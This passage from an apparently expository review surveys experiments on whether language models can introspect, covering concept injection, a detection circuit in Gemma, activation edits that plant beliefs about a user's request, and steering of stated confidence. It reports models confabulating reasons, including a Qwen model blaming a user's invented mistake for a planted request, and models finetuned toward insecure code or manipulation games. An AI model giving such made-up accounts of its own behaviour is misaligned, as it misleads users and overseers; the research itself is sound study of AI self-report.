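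But Qwen's answers to two of the 20 questions suggest that the injections made it less certain. Without an injection, it said yes when asked whether it could remember previous conversations and whether a household fire could destroy a diamond. With injections, it said yes to each only a little more than half the time. The comparison is rough because Qwen answered each question only once without an injection.

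Questions that resembled the detection question produced more false claims. Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen that they could give it the sensation of having hands and would do so on half of the trials. When they injected a concept at a layer and strength that favoured detection, Qwen claimed to feel hands 29% of the time. In another version, they said that Donald Trump would inject thoughts into a cow's mind on half of the trials. Qwen agreed that he was doing so in 16.3% of coherent replies when they injected a concept into Qwen, and never when they did not. The rates for the real detection question were higher at these settings, so a bias toward false claims can explain only part of the detection rate.

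Another approach is to ask a question that can't be answered "yes". A researcher commenting on the LessWrong post *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* describes injecting a concept into one of five sentences and asking the model which one. Larger models located it more accurately. Hahami and colleagues ran a similar test with ten sentences, and even their small Llama model did well when the injection came early enough. A bias toward answering "yes" can't explain these results, but the models could have succeeded by noticing which sentence looked odd.

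### Where the concept's name comes from

A vector for oceans also makes the model more likely to say "oceans", so naming the concept correctly does not show that the model had access to it.

In the concept-mismatch test, the model doesn't have to name the injected concept. The experimenter asks whether it detects an injected thought about oceans, then injects either that concept or a very different one, such as masquerades. If the model's reports track the content of its state, it should lean towards "yes" when the concepts match and "no" when they don't. If the reports reflect only a general disturbance, the answers would be about the same in both cases.

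The replication on 14 open models included this test, pairing each of 50 concepts with the five whose vectors differed most from its own. No model showed a statistically significant difference between matching and mismatched injections. In most models, the matching injection produced the larger shift for only about half of the concepts, as expected by chance.

This is good evidence against concept-specific detection in these models, but the test could miss a weak ability. Averaging over seven layers and five strengths could hide detection that occurs at only a few of these settings. A vector for oceans may also stand out less in a conversation that already mentions oceans, which would make detection harder in the matching condition.

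Some evidence also suggests that information about the concept persists after the injection. In the nine-concept experiment described earlier, Qwen 32B chose the injected concept from a list more often than chance after the vector was removed. Lederman and Mahowald accept that the effects of steering persist but point out that this does not show that the model recognises them as facts about its own state. A leftover trace could make the model more likely to choose the concept without any self-knowledge.

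In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, the models often made the same mistake. When Qwen claimed to detect an injected concept but named the wrong one, it said "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (74.8%). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Qwen may favor "apple" because it is the model's default example of a word. When asked to "Name a word" with no injection, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%. Llama gives it only 0.01%, so Llama's preference needs another explanation. Excluding "apple", the wrong guesses still tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

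Lederman and Mahowald argue that if detection carried information about the concept, wrong guesses would be related to it. Their scoring weakens this argument because the grader counted any related guess as correct, so only unrelated guesses could count as wrong. The low rate of correct naming and the repeated default answers are better evidence for their view, because a model with partial access to the concept should guess it or something related more often.

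Further experiments measured detection and naming separately. In one, Lederman and Mahowald changed the model's earlier reply from "Ok." to the name of the concept, such as "Bread." This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points, depending on the layer, but its detection rate by at most 11.4. In another, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injection had been in the middle or later layers. At the earlier layers, stopping the injection made no clear difference, so an injection that keeps making the word more likely while Qwen answers cannot explain every correct name.

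The third experiment measured how far into its reply Qwen named a concept. Wrong guesses came about 12 words in, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Qwen often stated whether it had detected something with its first word. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model detects a disturbance, defaults to a guess such as "apple", and names the correct concept only if the steering has time to override that default.

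### Inferring an injection from the conversation

The first of these experiments also tested whether models infer an injection from odd text in the conversation. Neither Qwen nor Llama claimed a detection when the conversation contained an out-of-place reply, "Bread.", to an explanation of brain-like experiments, but nothing had been injected. Qwen's early commitment also suggests that it isn't inferring an injection from its own text, since a model that decides with its first word hasn't yet written anything in that reply to base the inference on.

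Lederman and Mahowald also showed each model a transcript in which a researcher asks another AI the detection question, and asked the model whether the researcher had injected a thought into that AI. Meanwhile, they injected a concept into the model reading the transcript. The transcript gave no evidence either way, but at many layers the models said yes about the other AI as often as they had about themselves.

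At those layers, the model's "yes" about itself is poor evidence of introspection. It may reflect a bias towards "yes" specific to questions about injections, which a question about penguins would not reveal. The model may also register a disturbance but wrongly attribute it to the AI in the transcript.

At some early layers, Qwen detected injections in itself much more often than in the other AI. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald interpreted this gap as evidence that the model has direct access to its own state. They then noticed that the question about the other AI came in a much longer prompt. When they asked about Qwen itself in the same long format, it answered "yes" less often. When they shortened the question about another AI, "yes" answers rose sharply, though they often stayed significantly below those for the question about Qwen itself. They write that they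 have lost confidence in their earlier interpretation.

The correction also affects several of Lederman and Mahowald's later tests. They chose the settings for those tests because the gap was large there, which is a weaker reason if prompt length produced much of the gap. They still conclude that the models they tested can introspect, but only in the sense of detecting that something unusual has happened.

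### Injected thoughts and strange prompts

Singh and colleagues dispute even that use of the word "introspection". They set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone (privileged access), and the model must represent something about its own representations, such as "my normal state has been altered" (second-order computation).

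Many apparent successes fail the first condition. Besides the work by Ji-An and colleagues described earlier, Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment on conflicting beliefs by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. The experimenters gave models text that contradicted a fact they had learned, such as a claim that the capital of France is Rome. They calculated from the activations how strongly each answer dominated, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the models to predict the group from examples.

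For the answer the model already knew, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the input embeddings of the two competing answers, "Paris" and "Rome", without the conflicting text. These classifiers reached 49% and 55%. The models could therefore have done the task by judging the answer words alone, perhaps by how common they are.

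Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a vector for the false answer and found that the model's prediction about its own beliefs moved to match. This is close to a planted-belief test. Singh and colleagues reply that if the model predicts the group from the two words, injecting a vector for one of them changes the input to that prediction. The prediction would move even if the model had no view of its own beliefs.

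Concept injection meets the first condition by design, but it is much harder to show that it meets the second. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation crossed a threshold. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on the internal state, but the program would not represent that state as its own. Dependence on internal states is not enough for introspection, because every computation in a language model depends on them, including classifying a film review as positive.

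In the prompt-only runs, Singh and colleagues told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. They called this the gaslight condition and compared it with ordinary concept injection.

When they could report only an injection or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, detecting a fair proportion of injections with very few false alarms. But they also frequently reported an injection in the gaslight condition. That alone doesn't discredit their reports, since "injection" was the closest available answer for a model that had detected something unusual.

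The researchers then added a third answer option, for manipulation through the prompt. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly said nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's pattern with two options but failed with three. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, almost never reported any intervention, so there were almost no detections to explain.

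Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity, but not that the models lack introspection. They accept that a model could genuinely monitor what is in its state without knowing how it got there, and that researchers could probably train models to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. Telling them apart would not settle whether a model introspects, because the model might have learned only the signature that each one leaves.

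The experiment leaves some doubt about how general the failure is, because detection rates varied greatly between concepts and the models were sensitive to wording. However, every wording that worked for a model with two answers failed with three.

### A circuit that detects disturbances

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* makes the best case that detection is more than bias, because it traces how the disturbance leads to the report. Most of its experiments used Gemma 3 27B.

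If detection came from a vector's overlap with a single "yes" direction, reversing a vector that caused detection would have the opposite effect. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the difference and its reverse separately. Both triggered detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs, compared with only 3.2% of pairs of concepts that the model usually missed. A single "yes" direction cannot explain the 23.3%, but a general loss of certainty could, because a disturbance in either direction might make the model less certain.

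The researchers next broke the activity of the feed-forward modules into features, each of which responds to a recognisable kind of text or disturbance. They identified a process with three steps:

1. The injected vector activates many "evidence carriers" in the layers just after it. Some respond to related subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is granite. Others respond to interjections and informal transitions in text.
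2. The evidence carriers suppress "gate" features in later layers. The gates promote "no" and are most active when nobody has injected anything.
3. With the gates suppressed, the default "no" loses support and the model can report a detection.

Macar and colleagues tested this by changing the features directly. Resetting the top gates to their values from runs without an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the suppressed values into runs without an injection produced detection reports in up to 25.1% of them. Switching off the evidence carriers for the most important gate roughly doubled that gate's activity. By contrast, changing the 200 features that most promoted "yes" had almost no effect on detection.

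The same changes affected naming much less. When the researchers began the reply with a statement that the model had detected a thought, resetting the gates reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Naming worked best for injections in late layers, whereas detection worked best for injections in middle layers. These results support Lederman and Mahowald's view that detection and naming are largely separate.

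OLMo-3.1-32B could tell runs with an injection from runs without one only after training that taught it to prefer some answers over others. To find out which part of that training mattered, Macar and colleagues took the version of the model from just before it and trained that version in several ways on 5,000 pairs of better and worse replies. That earlier version gave more false alarms than correct detections.

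| Training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | −11.5 |
| Imitate the better reply | −13.5 |
| Prefer the better reply to the worse one | +14.4 |
| Same, with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| Same, with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

The subject of the replies made little difference. Something about learning to favour one reply over another seems to matter, but Macar and colleagues did not identify what. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* suggests that the character Anthropic trains into Claude may make introspection possible. The OLMo results support a role for such training but show that some detection can arise without Anthropic's version.

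The circuit makes a simple yes-bias unlikely in Gemma, but it does not rule out every form of bias. Many of the gates correspond to words that appear in or just before negative answers in general, so they may also support "no" on factual questions. If they do, suppressing them would shift the answers to those questions towards "yes" too. Measuring the gates while the model answers questions about penguins or the Earth would help to test this.

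The circuit is also compatible with generic anomaly detection. Macar and colleagues describe it as an anomaly detector, and many kinds of disturbance converge on the same gates. In Singh and colleagues' terms, it could be an elaborate version of the program with a threshold. Macar and colleagues concede that it is hard to distinguish simulated from genuine introspection, or even to say what the difference is. They also acknowledge that concept injection is highly artificial and that other kinds of self-report may use different mechanisms. Singh and colleagues cite this work as a first step towards the evidence they want.

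### A replication across many models

In December 2026, Shiller repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results he could explain without introspection. He also examined how the accuracy of a model's answers relates to its habit of denying mental states because it is an AI. He concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent self-knowledge and generally undermine the case for introspection.

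This conclusion conflicts less with the circuit in Gemma than it may seem to. The circuit shows that a disturbance can reach the report through several steps of processing, but Shiller doubts that such processing amounts to metacognition. His judgment also depends on his stated assumption that we shouldn't expect current training to produce introspection by default. Someone who initially thought introspection was likely could be less sceptical after seeing the same mixed results.

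Shiller concedes that definitive conclusions are not yet possible, because outside researchers cannot directly examine the models most likely to introspect. Singh and colleagues could not run their gaslight condition on the Claude model that Lindsey tested, and according to a comment on *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, nobody has run the mismatch test on Claude either. Shiller argues that researchers at the companies that build these models now have to show that their models are different.

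## Does a model's explanation of its own behaviour reveal an edited belief?

Explaining its behaviour requires a model to connect the planted state to an action, whereas reporting an injected thought only requires it to state that something is there and perhaps what it is. Suppose an experimenter plants the belief that it is raining and the model recommends taking an umbrella. For its explanation to reveal the planted belief, the model must have used that belief in making the recommendation and must then name it as the reason.

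### What a correct explanation has to rule out

A model can correctly explain its behaviour without access to the belief that caused it. People usually recommend umbrellas because of rain, so anyone could guess that explanation from the recommendation alone. A better test would plant either the belief that it is raining or the belief that the sun is fierce. Both could lead the model to recommend an umbrella, but only a model with access to its beliefs could reliably report which one was the cause.

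Models also readily make up reasons for choices that had none. In one experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), random sampling determined a model's choice in a game, and the researchers added that choice to the conversation. The model's explanations matched whichever choice had come up. When the researchers instead supplied a choice and a reason in advance, the model gave the supplied reason.

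### How well people explain themselves

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had 81 students memorise word pairs and later name things such as a detergent. The pair "ocean-moon" was meant to make them think of "Tide". Eight such pairs raised the average share of target answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box. In another study, shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

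Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own behaviour by judging which causes are plausible, without observing their own thinking. If so, an outsider should be able to explain it just as well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a job application in which five details varied, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee. Readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating, while observers who had not seen the application guessed the effects. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses at 0.98. For the other three qualities, the readers' correlations were between −0.31 and 0.14, and the observers did no better or worse.

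Even an accurate explanation is weak evidence of self-knowledge if an observer could have given the same one. But Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and they acknowledge that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stockings study concerns the causes of a decision, whereas introspection should be about the process of deciding. A planted belief partly avoids this objection because it is a state inside the model, while the position of the stockings was outside the person choosing.

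People also explain choices they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at pairs of photographs and chose the more attractive face. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. They noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and at most 26% by any measure. Their reasons for choosing the swapped photographs were as confident and detailed as those for their real choices, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness. It also occurs with text. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI-written answers and missed 91% of the swaps.

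But people who say nothing may still have noticed. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants pointed out 16.9% of swaps immediately, but by the time the researchers had asked about problems in general, 75% of participants had mentioned one. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) found in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that people's pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they reported the swap. Some of the comparisons involved few people, but the finding suggests that choice blindness is partly reluctance to speak up.

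### Editing what a model takes its request to be

Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, tested whether models notice a change to what the user has just asked for. Ou used six open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, that write out their reasoning before answering. Each received a request such as "Write a haiku about a cellphone." While the model read the end of the prompt, Ou added activations recorded when the same model was about to write about something else, such as a quark.

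Ou used eight topics, including mitochondria, blockchain and antibiotics, and paired each requested topic with a different planted one. In some runs the model had to quote the request word for word, and in others it reasoned and wrote the haiku as usual. Each kind of run had four versions: no warning, a vague remark that something was off, an instruction to re-read the request, and a sentence naming the real topic.

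When given no warning, the models quoted the planted topic in 47 of the 48 combinations of model and topic pair. Two models usually ran out of space before finishing a haiku, so Ou scored haikus only for the other four. The table shows the topics of those haikus.

| Warning | Planted topic only | Both topics | Requested topic only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Something is off | 80% | 10% | 4% | 5% |
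| Re-read the request | 77% | 13% | 4% | 6% |
| Names the real topic | 92% | 5% | 3% | 0% |

Warnings led some models to mention both topics, but only 3% to 4% of haikus returned fully to the requested one. Warnings also have a limited effect on people. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* found that warnings helped people notice swaps sooner, but not more often.

Ou also examined how one model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, reasoned after a warning. In 29% of 72 cases, it attributed the discrepancy to the user, for example by inventing a correction or a change of mind. The share was 8% after the vague warning and 46% after the one that named the real topic. In one run, the user had asked about blockchain and Ou had planted mitochondria. The model wrote that the user "probably wanted blockchain but wrote mitochondria by mistake", then discussed mitochondria.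 In the other 71% of cases, it kept to the planted topic without inventing such an explanation.

These results include both a success and a failure of self-report. If the edit made the model take the user's request to be about quarks, then "you asked for a haiku about a quark" is false about the user but accurately reports the model's state. It also identifies the belief that led to the haiku, much as someone who misheard a request can correctly say what they thought they heard. The self-report fails later, when the model invents a mistake by the user to explain why the warning mentions a cellphone.

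The evidence is narrow. Ou worked alone, with eight topics in one fixed arrangement and fairly small models. Repeated runs of the same combination gave nearly identical results, so the 96 haikus behind each row of the table amount to about 32 independent cases. The figure for blaming the user comes from a single model and depends on a difficult judgment. Ou labelled 24 of the 72 cases by hand and agreed with the language model grader on 21 of them. The effect was also weak in a Qwen model without reasoning training.

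### A belief, a misreading or a plan?

Ou argues that the edit planted a belief rather than merely corrupting the model's reading of its prompt. One reason is a control in which the user typed a request for the topic that Ou would otherwise have planted, and the warning named a different topic. The small Qwen model followed the explicit warning in six of eight cases. The planted request therefore persisted despite a correction that usually overrode a typed one.

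This control also counts against calling the planted state a belief. Beliefs should respond to evidence, and the model usually changed course when its understanding of the request came from reading, but the edited state behaved differently. Ou recorded the added activations just before the model wrote about the planted topic, so they may have contained a plan to write about quarks as well as, or instead of, a belief about what the user wanted. A strong enough plan could also affect the quotation.

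Other results make it unlikely that the edit simply pushes the model towards a word. Ordinary steering vectors either left the topic unchanged or made the text degenerate into repetition. Ou's method could also plant an instruction to write in French, to answer with a sonnet, or not to write a haiku at all. In the single run shown for each, the model defended the planted instruction when the user asked whether it was sure. When the user later named the true request, the model produced the right output but responded as if the user had changed their mind.

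### Why the models did not suspect an edit

Ou reports that the models never raised the possibility that someone had altered them, whereas in Lindsey's experiments Opus 4.1 sometimes detected injected concepts. According to Ou, a model can compare an added concept with an intact record of the conversation, but has nothing to compare with when the edit changes the record itself. This explanation fits Lindsey's finding that editing earlier activations could make Opus 4.1 accept a prefilled word as one it had intended.

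An experiment with text also shows that a readable record can help a model reject false claims about its earlier choice. Wu had fifteen models choose between two answers, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine of the models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials when their original choice and reasoning were still in the conversation. When the first reply contained only a label and no reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still rejected nearly every false claim.

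But Ou's models did have a record to check, because the real request was in the prompt. In one control, Ou left the request and the explicit warning untouched and edited only a neutral instruction that came after them. The planted topic still appeared in the quotation in seven of eight cases. Some of the haikus mentioned both topics, and the small Qwen model sometimes identified what the user had really wanted. A missing record cannot fully explain why a model fails to suspect an edit if the model can still state the correct request.

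Nisbett and Wilson's theory suggests another reason. Blaming the user is a more plausible guess, because users often correct themselves or make mistakes, while few training texts are likely to describe someone changing an assistant's activations. Lindsey suggested this unusual explanation in the prompt, but Ou's main prompts didn't mention it. In a smaller test, Ou told models that they had been modified, and they still wrote about the planted topic, but this doesn't show how they would have answered a direct question about an injection.

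Like some people in the choice-blindness studies, the models may have detected a disturbance without reporting it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests that a vector trained to improve detection in Gemma may work partly by counteracting the gates that promote "no" by default. Ou's models are also weaker than Opus 4.1, and Ou leaves open whether larger models would show the same result. To test the missing-record explanation properly, an experimenter would need to ask one model the same question after each of two edits, one that adds a concept and one that overwrites the request.

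### Preferences learned from examples

Models have described their reasons more accurately when finetuning planted them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose as 100 different characters would. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight w between −100 and 100 and scored each option by

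score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅

where each a is the option's value on one attribute, converted to a common scale. The character always chose the option with the higher score.

Suppose Macbeth weighted ceiling height at 80, floor area at −40, and everything else at zero. A condo with values of 0.9 for height and 0.5 for area would score 72 − 20 = 52. One with values of 0.2 and 0.1 would score 16 − 4 = 12, so Macbeth would choose the first.

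The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character but did not include the weights in the training data. To check that training had worked, they had the models make 50 new choices per character and estimated the weights behind those choices. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making a decision as each character and report how much each attribute mattered. The models could not infer the weights from their earlier choices, because those choices were not in the conversation.

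The reports correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before finetuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge about what people like in a condo cannot explain the result. At 0.54, the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, so they are informative but imprecise. Training on correct reports for other characters raised both correlations to about 0.75.

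People can do well on a similar task. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between homes or films, then report how much weight they had given to each of nine attributes. The correlation between the reported weights and those inferred from the choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which made the task easier, but the averages fell only slightly when these participants were excluded.

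Morris and colleagues also showed observers all of a participant's choices and paid them for accurate guesses about how much weight the participant gave each attribute. Participants were more accurate about themselves than the observers were. This is evidence that people sometimes have access to their reasons, at least for deliberate choices based on listed attributes. Nisbett and Wilson studied hidden influences, which are very different.

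Plunkett and colleagues did not compare their finetuned models with an observer that had the same information. The original models had not seen Macbeth's choices, so testing them does not show how well an outsider could estimate the weights after studying those choices. The finetuned models may have learned about Macbeth as a reader learns about a character, then used that knowledge both to make choices and to report the weights. A useful comparison would be another model that estimates the weights from the same 50 choices. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether their models introspect, and acknowledge that finetuning may have taught the models to report the weights as a side effect, which would be a case of causal bypassing.

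### One vector for behaviour and self-description

Betley and colleagues (2025) planted broader dispositions. Lindsey recounts that they finetuned models to make risky decisions, and that the models then called themselves risk-seeking. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reran three of Betley and colleagues' experiments on open models. They trained one model to prefer gambles to guaranteed rewards, another to write insecure code, and a third to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get a person to say a chosen word before the model says it.

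They then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The table gives the share of answers they classified as self-aware.

| How the disposition was planted | Risky choices | Insecure code | Make Me Say, "ring" | Make Me Say, "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger weight change across all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Very small weight change in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
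| One trained steering vector | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

In the last row, a single vector reproduced the self-descriptions without any change to the weights, which connects this work to activation edits. Bozoukov and colleagues also tested vectors on the other experiment's questions. Vectors trained on risky choices produced self-aware answers to 18–22% of the questions about code, and vectors trained on insecure code did so for 10% or 11% of the questions about risk. The vectors therefore didn't produce a general tendency to admit to bad behaviour.

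Lindsey thinks an earlier result of this kind, by Wang and colleagues, points to an introspective mechanism. But a vector that promotes the idea of risk could make a model choose gambles and also answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. The vector would then cause both the behaviour and the description, and the model would not need to represent its own disposition. One control would be to ask the steered model about a cautious stranger. If it called the stranger risk-seeking too, its self-description would be no more informative than the pain reports of Ferrara's steered Llama, which named pain just as often in someone else's neutral text.

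This explanation works less well for Plunkett and colleagues' models, because no single idea could produce 500 random weights, some positive and some negative, for characters choosing things as different as condos and refrigerators.

### Why some reports succeed

The successful reports were answers to easier questions. Plunkett and colleagues asked how much each attribute mattered, so the models only had to estimate the importance of causes the researchers had already named. Questions about risk or insecure code also pointed to the planted disposition. Ou's models, however, would have had to think of an unusual cause themselves to explain the warning correctly. When Ou asked the models what their request was, their answers followed the planted state almost every time.

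Concept injection produced nearly the opposite pattern, since Qwen3-235B often detected an injection but seldom named the right concept. This may be because a model already uses a request or a preference to do its task. It needs the request to write the haiku, and it can use the same information when asked to quote the request. An injected concept such as dust plays no part in the task, so the model may have no established way to report it. The model doesn't need information about how the state arose in either case.

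An activation edit could test finetuned models for causal bypassing. After training a model on Macbeth's choices, an experimenter would look for the activations that carry the weight he gives to ceiling height and edit them to change that weight from 80 to −80. If the model's reports draw on the same state that drives its choices, both should reverse. If training taught the reports and choices separately, the model would start choosing low ceilings while still saying that it prefers high ones.

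## Does stated confidence follow an edited internal confidence signal?

Explanations are hard to score, but a stated confidence is a single number, so an experimenter can check whether it rises and falls with an edit. Working out what the edit changed is harder, because a model can be confident in an answer in more than one sense.

### Three kinds of confidence, and calibration

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" and, when asked how sure it is, gives 90%. That 90% is its stated confidence. Its token probability is the probability it assigned to the word "Canberra" when it wrote the answer. It may also have an internal estimate, which is a state that represents how likely the answer is to be right.

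A model's internal confidence, token probabilities and stated confidence can differ. A model with high internal confidence in an answer may split its probability between "Britain" and "the UK", so that neither has a high token probability. A model may also have an accurate internal estimate but still default to writing "90%".

Calibration measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them its stated confidence is 90%, and it gets 35 (70%) right. On the other 50 its stated confidence is 60%, and it gets 20 (40%) right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 20 percentage points in both groups, so the expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by group size, is also 20 points.

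If the model's internal estimates were also 90% and 60%, its reports described its own state accurately, even though the estimates themselves were wrong. A model that reported 55% every time would have a calibration error of zero, since it got 55 of the 100 right, but its reports would not show which answers had higher internal estimates. A planted-belief test therefore shouldn't score calibration. If an edit raises the internal estimate, a faithful report rises with it, even if that makes the model overconfident.

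### A signal stored when the answer ends

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested two hypotheses about when a model works out its stated confidence. The model might assess its answer only when asked for a rating, or it might do so automatically as it finishes answering, store the result, and retrieve it when asked.

Token order can separate the two, because the model processes the line break after its answer before it processes any later request for a rating. The researchers made steering vectors from trials with high and low stated confidence, then added them at different positions while Gemma 3 27B rated its answers to trivia questions.

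| Where they added the vector | Effect on stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Colon just before the answer | None |
| First token of the answer | None |
| Last token of the answer | Changed |
| Line break after the answer | Changed, most at layers 21–25 |
| Token after that line break | None |
| Colon just before the rating | Changed, most at layers 30–35 |

Steering at the line break shows that later processing responds to a signal there, but not that the model normally stores one there. In one of two experiments that address this, Kumaran and colleagues took the line-break activation from a question with low stated confidence and put it into a run with high stated confidence. The rating fell, although the question and answer had not changed, and the opposite swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had less effect.

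The other experiment stopped the final colon from reading particular earlier tokens. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Blocking the line break changed about 21% with a short prompt but had no effect with a longer one, perhaps because the information had already spread to the hundred or more tokens in between. The stored signal is therefore probably the main source of the rating, but the model can access it in several ways.

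Line-break activations explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while measures of token probability explained 10%, so the signal contains more than token probability. The edits also kept the activations within their natural range of variation. These results are some of the best evidence that a self-report can depend on a state the model forms before anyone asks about it. But the vectors came from trials sorted by stated confidence, so the signal could be an estimate of correctness or anything else that leads the model to state high confidence, such as a familiar topic.

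### Correctness in one direction, the number in another

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained two probes on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One predicted how often a model solved a problem over 50 attempts, and the other predicted its stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. Yet the two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. The model seems to have information about its likely success that its stated confidence mostly doesn't reflect.

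Two probes can learn different directions even for related properties, so the researchers also compared sets of ten directions. These were almost as far apart as random sets. But when the researchers made each direction by subtracting averages, the similarity reached 0.26 with a prompt that only asked the model to rate its confidence. It reached −0.63 when the model rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same reply. The separation between the two signals therefore depends on the prompt and the method.

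Miao and Ungar then used a vector to steer stated confidence. To make it, they gave a model the same problems under eleven versions of the prompt, most with a note telling it to express more or less confidence. The table shows the average stated confidence on maths problems when they added or subtracted the vector, scaled to three-quarters of the length of a typical activation.

| Model | Subtracted | No edit | Added |
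|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% | 45.3% | 85.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.1% | 64.7% | 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3% | 66.0% | 92.5% |

A vector made from instructions to sound more or less sure may only make the model give a higher or lower number. The model rated its confidence without solving the problem in these runs, so the results cannot show whether it also expected to do better.

The researchers also used steering to improve calibration. For each problem, they took the accuracy their first probe predicted and chose the steering strength that would, on average, make the model state that number as its confidence. Mistral's calibration error fell from 35.1 points to 3.3, and Qwen's from 36.0 to 10.7. This could help people who rely on the ratings, but it is not evidence of self-knowledge, because the researchers used the probe's estimate to set the ratings and the model itself may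 have had no access to that estimate.

### Telling a changed estimate from a changed number

An edit to a confidence signal could change an estimate the model uses, or it could only push the model towards certain words. If an edit lowers stated confidence from 80% to 40%, the model's other choices should show whether its estimate fell too.

| Choice offered to the model | If its estimate fell | If only the number fell |
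|---|---|---|
| Answer or say "I don't know" | Abstains more often | Abstains as often as before |
| Risk two coins to win one if the answer is right | Refuses, because the bet breaks even at 67% | Accepts |
| Keep its answer or ask a better-informed model | Asks for help more often | Asks as often as before |
| Stop or check its work | Checks more often | Checks as often as before |

In unedited models, such choices carry information about confidence. In the pilot study *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a model bet a fictional currency on its own judgments. It was right about 99% of the time when it bet 40,000 coins or more, and much less often when its bets were small. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single belief from bets, decisions and stated probabilities combined, and found that the stated probabilities of highly capable models were fairly good measures of that belief.

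*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a stricter check. If a stated probability is the belief behind a choice, it should reflect all the model's information relevant to that choice. An observer who knows the stated probability should then not predict the truth any better after learning which option the model chose. If the observer does predict better, the choice was based on information that the stated probability doesn't reflect.

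An edit can also push a model directly towards saying "I don't know", so a change in abstention alone does not show that stated confidence follows an internal confidence signal. The test is more convincing when a vector built from stated confidence numbers also changes abstention, or when the edit targets the evidence that confidence should depend on.

### Stimulating a monkey's visual cortex

Neuroscientists had tried editing the evidence in animals, which cannot state their confidence as a number. In *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision* (2014), Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues trained two monkeys to judge which of two directions a cloud of dots was moving in. On some trials, the monkeys could take a smaller but certain reward instead of answering, and they did so more often when the motion was weak. On half the trials, the researchers passed a small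 current through a part of the visual cortex whose neurons respond to one direction of motion.

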